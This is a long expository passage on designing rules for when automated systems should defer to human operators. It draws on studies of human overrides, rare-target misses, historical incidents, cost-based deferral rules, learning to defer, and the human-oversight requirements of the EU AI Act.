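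People are also inconsistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements and applied it to new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a model always gives the same answer for the same data.

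Meehl knew that a person could sometimes predict better than a formula. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so the formula predicts that he will go this Friday. The clinician knows that Glotz has just broken his leg and predicts that he won't.

A clue has to be strong to justify overriding the formula. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the odds in its favour are 9 to 1, so the clue must be more than nine times as likely to appear when the formula is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets that threshold, but hearing that Glotz seemed tired on Thursday probably doesn't.

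People who override a formula because of weak clues, as well as strong ones such as a broken leg, can lose more correct predictions than they gain. Suppose a formula that always predicts a visit is right on 900 of 1,000 Fridays, and Glotz has a broken leg on 10 of the 100 Fridays he stays at home. A friend who overrides the formula only on those 10 is right 910 times. If the friend also overrides it on 40 Fridays when Glotz seems tired, and tiredness makes no difference, about 36 of those overrides will be wrong and 4 right. The friend's total then falls to about 878, which is worse than the formula's 900.

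People can also make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to what they know. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews laboratory studies in which forecasters had information that a model lacked but did not make full use of it or learn to give it more weight. Business students did better in a 1998 experiment in which they heard rumours about how a series of figures would change. They made good use of the true rumours and quickly recognised the false ones.

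Meehl's evidence matters less for out-of-pattern inputs than it may seem to. The studies averaged over the kinds of cases the formula was built for, whereas a system defers cases where it is likely to be inaccurate. If the formula is right only half the time on those cases, any clue that favours another answer justifies an override. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the useful question is often whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm an organisation can run, rather than which of the two performs better on average.

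### Two studies of overrides

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how people respond to incorrect scores. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records from welfare, health and criminal justice agencies. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros in place of real values.

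De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The workers investigated 66% of all reports that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the investigated reports, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those that were underscored and 15% of the others.

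The workers had heard the phone call, which the tool had not used, and could look up the correct records in the county's data system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, and ask whether workers hired later would do as well. The workers apparently corrected many scores without realising that the tool had a fault. The study is limited because it looks back at past decisions and treats the recalculated score as the right one, although that score is also only a prediction. It shows that workers can resist a wrong score, but not that they predict better than a correctly calculated one.

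Judges did worse in a study of bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial and judges often overrule it. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

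This comparison is difficult because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges as evidence of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10%, who beat the algorithm, had about as much experience as their colleagues but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

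Both groups used the court record in much the same way, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. They treated another person's crime as a reason to make an exception, though it was almost no evidence about the defendant in court.

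The two results are compatible because many of the call workers' overrides corrected a faulty input they could check elsewhere, while the judges were mostly overruling an algorithm that worked. Neither study singled out rare or out-of-pattern cases, so both are indirect evidence about deferral. They suggest that a designer should ask what information the operator will have that the system lacks, and which operator will receive the case.

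### Misses rise when targets are rare

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate may raise more than 500 alarms for every real one. An operator who checks these alarms is looking for a rare target, and people miss rare targets far more often than common ones.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists at a hospital by slipping 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into their normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing that it was a study. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association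 for Psychological Science, describes an airport screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Search task | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in simulated luggage | 7% (in half of pictures) | 30% (in 1% of pictures) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% (in half of scans) | 30% (in about 1% of scans) |
| Illegal items in a game | 8% (each above 1%) | 73% (each below 0.15%) |

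The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work in the hospital. All six readers found seven of those in the later session, so their signs were visible. The two conditions differed in the frequency of cancer, but also in that one was real work and the other an experiment. Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic.

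People probably miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. Both habits are usually sensible, since a faint shadow is less likely to be cancer when few patients have the disease. Haste may explain some of the misses in laboratories, since volunteers in one experiment caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last response. Haste is a weaker explanation for radiologists' misses, because radiologists have to file a report on each scan.

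The effect is also hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at.

How often operators miss real problems depends on how common those problems are among the cases they see, not how common they are in the world. If a better detector cuts false alarms until half of the alarms are real, operators should miss fewer real problems. But the game shows that they may still overlook an unusual kind of problem, such as a fault that appears once in a thousand alarms, even when they expect to find something wrong.

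### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein studied experts who make good decisions under pressure. In their joint paper, they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable clues and the expert has had the chance to learn those clues through practice with quick, clear feedback.

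People can learn to judge well when events are predictable and feedback is quick and clear. Some nurses in newborn intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not explain how. They had seen many sick babies and found out quickly which ones developed infections. Experts who make long-term political forecasts get slow, ambiguous feedback about events that are hardly predictable, and in a long study they did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

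Practice with misleading feedback can be worse than no practice. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician in the early twentieth century who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them.

People seldom get enough practice with rare events to judge them well. A forecaster at a tsunami centre may see one magnitude 9 earthquake in a career, and operators of reliable automation lose even their routine practice, as Bainbridge warned. Skill also doesn't transfer as far as people expect. Firefighters who know house fires well have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when its heat shielding is damaged. Designers can't rely on operators to report when a case is beyond their skill, because Kahneman and Klein found that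 confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. They do think that real experts can often recognise an unfamiliar situation, though that doesn't mean the experts know what to do about it.

Experts also rely on stored cases. In the 1980s, Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered only one plan. The commanders recognised the fire as a familiar type, remembered a response that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and if that didn't fix the problem, they moved on to the next most plausible plan. Chess masters work similarly, drawing on an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 remembered patterns.

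Like a scenario database, a fire commander's memory is a collection of past cases with gaps in it, and the closest match can be wrong. The commander's advantage comes after the match, from checking the remembered response against the current fire and adapting it. This takes time, so an operator with only a few seconds may offer little beyond the first match, and a computer can search far more cases.

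### Petrov and the Vincennes

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alerts.

Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because the five reported would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar also showed no missiles. The satellite software counted launches but had no information about how a country would start a nuclear war. Petrov's expectation about a first strike was therefore an example of what Meehl called a broken leg, a relevant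 fact that the formula leaves out.

Petrov also said that he had thought the odds were about even. A single correct guess at those odds is weak evidence of skill, and people remember him because he guessed correctly. His reasons were simple enough to write down in advance, for example as a rule that no satellite alarm counts as an attack until radar confirms it, but somebody has to think of such a rule before it is needed.

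The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. Within about seven minutes, the crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system, one of the Navy's most advanced, recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf the year before, and commanders had warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July. Navy investigators concluded that under stress, some of the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

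Petrov correctly doubted a false missile warning, while the Vincennes crew misread accurate data from their ship's system. Neither had practised on a real event of this kind or received feedback from earlier ones. Two famous cases cannot show how often people succeed in such situations, but the Vincennes shows that putting experienced people in charge does not guarantee a flexible response to a novel event.

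### Scharre's claim about novelty

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that wrote its policies on autonomous weapons. In a January 2025 debate on AI in nuclear command, reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he said, "Humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't." He argued that an AI system is effectively blind outside its training data, and that nobody has training data for a nuclear war. His opponent, Sarah Mineiro, replied that a missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so software that analyses the evidence faster gives people more time to decide.

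The second half of Scharre's claim is wrong as a general statement about the AI models of 2026. These models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and their training data cannot have contained proofs that nobody had found. They also write and repair software for purposes that are new to them.

It is easier to be inventive in mathematics and programming, though, because a model can try many ideas, discard the failures and check the result before anyone relies on it. A car on a freeway or an officer facing a missile alarm has one attempt and little time to check. Driverless cars in 2026 still behave much as Scharre described. For instance, a Waymo car tried to pass the weaving patrol car whose purpose Hogan had guessed at once.

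The first half of the claim is also too broad. Hogan could make sense of the patrol car because he had spent years around other drivers and police. Nobody has comparable experience of nuclear war, so Scharre's point about missing data applies to the officer as well as the software. People may still reason about it better than a narrow warning system by drawing on general knowledge of what governments want, as Petrov did. But a general-purpose model also has a great deal of such knowledge, so having it no longer distinguishes people from all machines.

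Scharre also pointed out that a warning system could perform well through years of peace, gain people's trust, and then fail in its first crisis. The same could happen with an operator whose record consists of routine cases. To find out whether people or models handle unfamiliar cases better in a particular job, a designer has to give both the same unfamiliar cases under the same time limits and compare their answers.

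### Measuring operators on rare cases

Airports already test their X-ray screeners during normal work. In many countries, the Threat Image Projection system inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage, and a message afterwards informs the screener that the threat was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. A driverless-car company could similarly mix recorded scenes into the live requests it sends its remote agents, as long as a test never delays a real car.

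Test cases can also improve performance. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 displays with feedback. For about half of the students, all of the added displays contained a T, and for the rest, half of them did. Both groups found more of the Ts in the other displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The added displays seem to help by making people expect the target more often. In further experiments, they mainly helped people find targets that looked like the test ones, so using guns as test cases may do little to help screeners find an unfamiliar kind of explosive.

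Evidence on whether adding targets helps people find rare ones is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases did not lead to more detected cancers than having two people screen each scan.

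A few test cases reveal little about one operator's accuracy. If an operator gets 8 out of 10 right, the true success rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. A company can pool results to judge its operators as a group, but the bail study suggests that a group average may hide a few people who are much better than the rest.

For events that involve a whole control room, such as a tsunami or a reactor accident, designers need simulators to test operators. But people are more alert than usual in an exercise because they expect something to go wrong. The mammogram study shows how much this could matter, since radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the laboratory session and 30% of the same cancers in normal work. A more realistic exercise would include long uneventful shifts, and people outside the team would write the scenario so that operators cannot guess it. The exercise should also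 record how long operators take, because a correct tsunami warning is of little use after the wave has arrived.

Test cases and simulators cover only the situations someone thought to include, so the designer should also compare operators with the system on inputs it actually deferred. The system can record the answer it would have given without acting on it, and specialists can later determine the correct answer. Suppose they review 200 deferred inputs and find the following.

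| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 110 | 40 |
| Operator wrong | 20 | 30 |

The operator was right 150 times and the system 130 times. Only the 60 inputs that exactly one of them got right help in choosing between them, and the operator was right on 40 of those. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. On the 30 inputs that both got wrong, deferral only added delay, and a safe fallback might have been better.

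Sometimes no one ever learns the right answer. A court doesn't learn whether a detained defendant would have come back for trial, and a company may not learn whether a car that stopped could have driven on safely. Assigning deferred inputs to operators at random at least allows a fair comparison of the operators, as it did with the judges.

An operator who is less accurate than the algorithm may still know something useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a test for this. The tester pairs cases that are the same or nearly the same in the algorithm's data, then repeatedly swaps the expert's predictions within pairs at random. If the swapped predictions are usually less accurate than the originals, the expert must be using information that the algorithm lacks. In a simulated example, the test correctly detected this extra information even though the expert's errors were much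 larger than the algorithm's. A designer who gets that result could look for the missing information and add it to the system's data, or ask the operator for only that information instead of the whole decision.

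## Setting the rule for when to defer

A designer who has measured how often the system and its operators are wrong still needs a rule for deciding which inputs to defer. The rule can't depend on accuracy alone, because some errors do more harm than others. Interrupting an operator who is slightly more accurate than the system may well be worthwhile for a scan that could show a tumour, but may not be for a postcard that could be misrouted.

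### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read written characters, published the standard rule in 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining to answer costs c. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should answer only if that is less than c, which means only if

p > 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the system answers when it is more than 80% sure. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the system only has to determine whether p is above this threshold, so it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%. Even that can be hard for neural networks, because their probabilities are often unreliable.

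Chow's rule works well for the mail sorter's familiar inputs. The sorter accepts the clear 7, at 98% probability, and declines the smudged digit, at 50%. But it also accepts the Hindi letter as a 7, at over 99.9999%. The rule is the best possible one if the probabilities are right, but the sorter's probability for the Hindi letter is wrong.

The rule also assigns the same penalty whenever the system defers. That is reasonable if a clerk reads every deferred letter correctly for a fixed wage, but not if the clerk is more likely to misread some letters than others.

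### Comparing the system, the operator and the fallback

To allow for the operator's mistakes, let s be the chance that the system is wrong on an input and h the chance that the operator is. If an error costs L, asking costs a and waiting costs w, deferring is cheaper than answering when

s × L > h × L + a + w.

Suppose the system is wrong on 20% of inputs of this kind, and we assign a loss of 100 to an error, 12 to a safe fallback, 5 to asking the operator and 0 to waiting.

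| Response | Cost if the operator errs 10% of the time | Cost if the operator errs 18% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | 20 | 20 |
| Operator answers | 10 + 5 = 15 | 18 + 5 = 23 |
| Safe fallback | 12 | 12 |

Asking an operator is better than letting the system answer only if the operator errs less than 15% of the time. The operator who errs 10% of the time is therefore worth asking, but the one who errs 18% of the time is not, although both are more accurate than the system. Delay can also reverse the choice. If waiting adds 6 to the expected loss, deferring to the better operator has an expected loss of 21, and the system should answer instead. The fallback has a lower expected loss than either in all these cases, so a designer who compares only the machine with the human would miss the best option.

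Some kinds of error are often more harmful than others. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that uses weather and river flow to judge whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which is warm enough to harm salmon. They weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as an expert review, and a false alarm 3 times as heavily. With these weights, the system needs a different threshold for each label. If the expert is never wrong, it should defer a day it has labelled safe when the chance of error exceeds 1% (1/100), and a day it has labelled warm when that chance exceeds 33% (1/3).

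In simulations with experts who make mistakes, deferring to an expert who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while deferring to one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The system itself would have been right on about 93% of the deferred days, because the rule also defers many days with only a small chance of a very serious mistake.

Most of the saving in this study did not need an expert. Letting the classifier decide every day in the ordinary way cost about 2.6 units a day, where one unit is the price of a review. Making it label a day warm on much weaker evidence cut that to about 0.6, and adding a perfect expert under Chow's rule cut it only to about 0.4. Designers should therefore try a cautious automatic answer as a safe fallback before they hire reviewers. However, the costs were illustrative, and less lopsided costs would have made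 the cautious answer less attractive.

If operators can handle only some inputs, the system should send those with the largest expected saving, which are not always the most uncertain. A day with a 30% chance of a 3-unit false alarm has an expected loss of 0.9 units. A day with a 2% chance of a 100-unit miss has an expected loss of 2 units, so it should go to the operator first.

### Combining ambiguity with novelty

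For out-of-pattern inputs, the best rule is the weighted sum of expected error and novelty that Franc and colleagues identified. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a version in which the system declines when

(1 − k − n) × (1 − p) + n × r > k.

Here p is again the probability of the most likely label, and r is how many times more likely the input would be under the novel source than under the familiar one. The weight k depends on the penalty for declining a familiar input, and n depends on the penalty for answering a novel one. Both weights also depend on how common novel inputs are.

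Suppose k and n are both 0.1. For an input that looks entirely familiar (r = 0), the system declines if its chance of error is above 12.5%. At r = 0.5 it declines above 6.25%, and once r exceeds 1 it declines however confident it is. That would stop the mail sorter from accepting the Hindi letter. If n is zero, novelty has no effect and the rule is the same as Chow's.

Narasimhan and colleagues also show why no confidence threshold can replace the second term. For example, a classifier trained on three animals might be given two pictures, one with a 1% chance of showing a fourth animal and the other with a 90% chance. If the three known animals are equally likely in each picture, the classifier gives each animal 33% both times, because it divides all the probability among the labels it has. Any threshold therefore treats the two pictures alike, though the system should answer the first and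 decline the second.

Nobody knows r in advance, so Narasimhan and colleagues suggest replacing it with an existing novelty detector's score, or training on live inputs that include some novel ones. Either way, the rule misses the novel inputs that the detector misses. The rule also identifies only when the system should not answer. A picture that is new to the classifier may be just as new to the operator, in which case a fallback is the better choice.

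### Learning to defer

The cost comparison requires the operator's chance of error on each kind of input, not just an overall average. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training the system to account for these differences, and called this learning to defer. Their example is a melanoma classifier that does badly on tumours without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the classifier should answer despite its low confidence. If the operator's expected loss is the same on every input, the method reduces to ordinary rejection at a fixed cost.

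Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, devised a training method that much later work builds on. Each training example consists of an input, its correct label and the answer an expert gave. Engineers add one output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier, which then divides a total of 100% among the labels and "defer". Training minimises

loss = −log q(correct label) − e × log q(defer),

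where q is the share the network gives to an output, and e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Raising the share for "defer" therefore reduces the loss only on examples that the expert got right.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal result of this training is the best possible rule when all errors are equally serious and there is no penalty for asking. The system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most likely label. If that label has a probability of 80% and the expert is right on 90% of such inputs, the network should give 0.8/1.9 = 42% to the label and 0.9/1.9 = 47% to "defer", so it defers. Designers can add a penalty for asking.

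Learning to defer can beat a confidence threshold because the threshold doesn't reflect the operator's strengths. Designers could fix that by training one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then comparing the two. Training them together has the further advantage that the classifier can specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case with two groups of inputs, where the expert handles the larger group perfectly and the classifier can only draw a straight line between classes. A classifier trained alone tries to fit one line to both groups and fits neither. Training it with the expert's record lets it fit the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag expect the gain to be largest when data are scarce or the model is small.

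The expert may also use information that the model never receives, such as a patient's other test results. The training data can still show on which kinds of input this information helps.

### Learned rules on unfamiliar inputs

A learned deferral rule is a model trained on past cases, so it can fail on new ones. For example, it can learn that doctors do well on a certain kind of image only if the data include doctors' answers for such images. No such answers exist for an unprecedented input, so the rule extrapolates from whatever past cases the input resembles. An input that misleads the classifier may also mislead the deferral rule.

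A few examples may not be enough either. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that choose among several experts and found that training tends to favour whichever expert is best most often. The system may then overlook a specialist who is the right choice for one input in a thousand, because doing so hardly affects average performance. The paper's training method corrects for this and improved results on image classification and on choosing between language models. However, the experts were all trained models, and the correction still requires some examples of inputs on which the specialist is best.

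Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested deferral in glaucoma classification on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed the disease. They compared two learned deferral rules with five methods that estimate the classifier's uncertainty and defer when it is high. For each method, they raised the share of deferred images and measured accuracy on the rest, giving healthy and diseased eyes equal weight. That accuracy should keep rising if the method defers the right images.

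On ordinary images, both learned rules helped at first, but accuracy began to fall once one had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One had learned to defer mostly eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have got them wrong. Small changes in the cost setting also caused large jumps in the number of deferred images, which would make staffing hard to plan. Three of the five uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more images, while one, Monte Carlo dropout, got worse.

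Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the test images. Blur changed little, but with noise, the rule that had learned the shortcut lowered accuracy at every deferral rate, which means it was deferring images the classifier would have got right. Only two uncertainty methods still worked as intended. The better one, SWAG, runs each image through several versions of the network with slightly different weights and measures how much their answers vary.

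This is good evidence that a learned rule can break down when images change, but it doesn't show that learned rules are generally worse. The study covered one dataset and two learned rules. Training applied a fixed penalty for deferring to the doctor instead of using doctors' actual answers, so it left out the main advantage of learning to defer. Noise is also a weak substitute for a disease the system has never seen. When the researchers tried photographs from a different camera, every classifier did so badly that comparing deferral methods was pointless.

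In the river study, the learned rules handled change better. Yu and colleagues applied their classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's rule deferred on only 8% to 36% of days, because the classifier's confidence stayed high. Two learned rules deferred on 68% to 81% of days, and one of them had the lowest cost of any method at two stations. But on the original river, both cost more than having an expert review every day.

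A preset fallback performed best at the other eight stations. Its novelty detector flagged every day at every station as unfamiliar, so every day was sent for expert review. This worked because the simulated experts were perfect and had unlimited time. When Yu and colleagues fixed the share of reviewed days at 10%, 30% or 50%, no method was consistently best. The detector correctly identified the rivers as unfamiliar but didn't show which days most needed an expert.

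A designer can reduce the danger by letting the learned rule handle only inputs that the novelty detector does not flag, and deciding in advance how the system responds to the rest. This protects against failures on the inputs that the detector flags. It also keeps the response to those inputs simple enough for people to check beforehand.

### Operators whose reliability changes

Most learned rules assume that the operator is as reliable at the end of a shift as at the start. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy scans in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. In the cost example above, a decline of that size would make a good operator not worth asking.

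Mou and colleagues built a system that also uses the time and the operator's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it with a simulated radiologist who tires over the working week. Its average AUROC on chest X-rays was 84%, compared with 79% for a standard learned rule. They had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller. They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday pictures. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

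Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Feedback on recent answers mattered more when an operator departed from that pattern. But the system can measure an operator's performance only on the inputs it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired operator, it cannot detect when the operator has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional input to check.

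That remedy is of limited use for out-of-pattern inputs, because an operator's recent record consists almost entirely of routine questions.

### Deciding without reliable probabilities

All these rules need probabilities, which are least reliable for the inputs that matter most here. A designer can often manage with less. Rearranging the cost comparison shows that deferring is worthwhile when

s − h > (a + w) / L.

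The system should defer when its error rate exceeds the operator's by more than the cost of asking and waiting divided by the cost of an error. The designer needs to know only whether the gap is larger than that threshold. If asking costs 5 and an error costs 100, the operator's error rate must be more than 5 percentage points lower. If an error costs 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.05 points. If an error costs 10, it rises to 50 points, a gap few operators could achieve.

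The system should be more willing to ask a person when a mistake would be severe or impossible to undo. When an action is easy to reverse, the system can act at once and let a person correct it later. For example, a mail filter can quarantine a strange message without asking, but it should ask before deleting it. Mistakes can often be reversed only for a limited time. A warning centre can cancel a false tsunami warning within the hour, but if it delays a true warning by an hour, people cannot recover that time.

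Deferral doesn't work when the operator has too little time to respond. If the operator needs 30 seconds to understand a scene and the car has two seconds to act, the operator's accuracy is irrelevant. A fallback can sometimes give the operator enough time, as when a car stops before asking for help. When it can't, designers have to decide beforehand how the system will respond.

Finally, the rule should depend on whether the operator has, or can get, information that the system cannot. A dermatologist can touch a lesion or order a biopsy, but a remote agent who sees only the car's blurred picture can add much less.

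In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) modelled mathematically which judgements a person should make when a decision combines several. The value of asking a person depends on how much their judgement varies in ways the AI's does not predict, and on how much that variation affects the outcome. A large disagreement is not in itself a reason to ask, because if a model always scores papers two points too high, a designer can subtract two.

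They tested the idea on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using language models to score ten aspects of each. Adding human judgements on three aspects predicted the reviewers' overall scores almost as well as adding them on all ten. The human judgements came from a language model's reading of existing reviews, so the real saving in human effort may be smaller, but the result suggests that a system can often ask the operator one narrow question and decide the rest itself.

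The table applies these criteria to some typical cases.

| Situation | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Time to decide | What an operator could add | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large earthquake, doubtful magnitude | A false warning, mostly; a missed one, no | About 3 minutes | Little until sea-level readings arrive | Issue the worst-case warning |
| Driverless car stopped at confusing cones | Yes, while it stays stopped | Perhaps a minute | What the road crew probably meant | Ask a remote agent |
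| Skin lesion unlike any in the training data | Not if a cancer spreads | Days | An examination or a biopsy | Ask a dermatologist |
| Pedestrian steps in front of a car | No | About a second | Nothing in time | Brake |
| AI agent about to delete files that have no backup | No | Often hours | Whether anyone still needs them | Ask the owner |

These judgements are rough, and two designers may disagree about them. But designers can write them down and test them in exercises before the event, which they can't do with a probability that a network produces only when it receives an input unlike anything in its training data.

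### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The law may also limit the designer's choice. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The aim of this oversight, as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.

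The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do under the law. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. They must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

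These requirements concern what people can do and leave the deferral rule open. Article 14 does not specify how uncertain a system must be before it has to ask a person, or how accurate or fast the overseer must be. A system that never defers could apparently comply if a competent person can monitor it and step in, while sending every hard case to a person may not satisfy the article if that person cannot understand the cases. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist, and report in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the Act offers limited operational guidance and leaves room for interpretation.

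Article 14's requirement was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review places critical infrastructure in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one. The delay gives the standards body time to explain how companies can comply, which may settle some of what the article leaves open. Companies that follow the published standards will be legally presumed to comply.

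### Plotting error against the answer rate

Designers can check a deferral rule by plotting the system's error rate against its answer rate, the share of inputs it answers itself. They run the system on test inputs with known answers, rank the inputs by how readily it would defer them, and calculate the error rate among the answered inputs at each threshold. That error rate should fall as the system answers fewer inputs.

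They should draw one curve for ordinary inputs and another for novel ones, such as the withheld categories described earlier. The following invented figures, which assume that 1% of inputs are novel, show why.

| Threshold | Ordinary inputs answered | Error on those | Novel inputs answered | Error on those | Error on all answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8% | 100% | 60% | 8.5% |
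| Loose | 90% | 4% | 80% | 65% | 4.5% |
| Medium | 80% | 2% | 60% | 70% | 2.5% |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 40% | 75% | 1.5% |

The rule works on ordinary inputs but defers the wrong novel ones, a problem the last column doesn't show. The system still answers the inputs on which it is confident but wrong, so its error rate on novel inputs rises from 60% to 75%. At the strict threshold, novel inputs make up less than 1% of the answers but about a third of the errors. Tightening the threshold further would not solve this, so the designer needs a better novelty detector or a different fallback.

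The curve covers only the inputs the system answers itself, so choosing a threshold also requires the operator's error rate on deferred inputs. Suppose that rate is 10%, and we assign a loss of 100 to each error and 5 to each deferral. The average loss on ordinary inputs is then 8 with no deferral, 5.1 at the loose threshold, 4.6 at the medium one and 6.6 at the strict one. The system makes the fewest errors at the strict threshold, but it defers too many inputs it would have got right.

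Counting the errors a rule catches can be equally misleading. One rule in the river study sent 93% of the classifier's errors to an expert, but it deferred three-quarters of all days and cost more than reviewing all of them would have.

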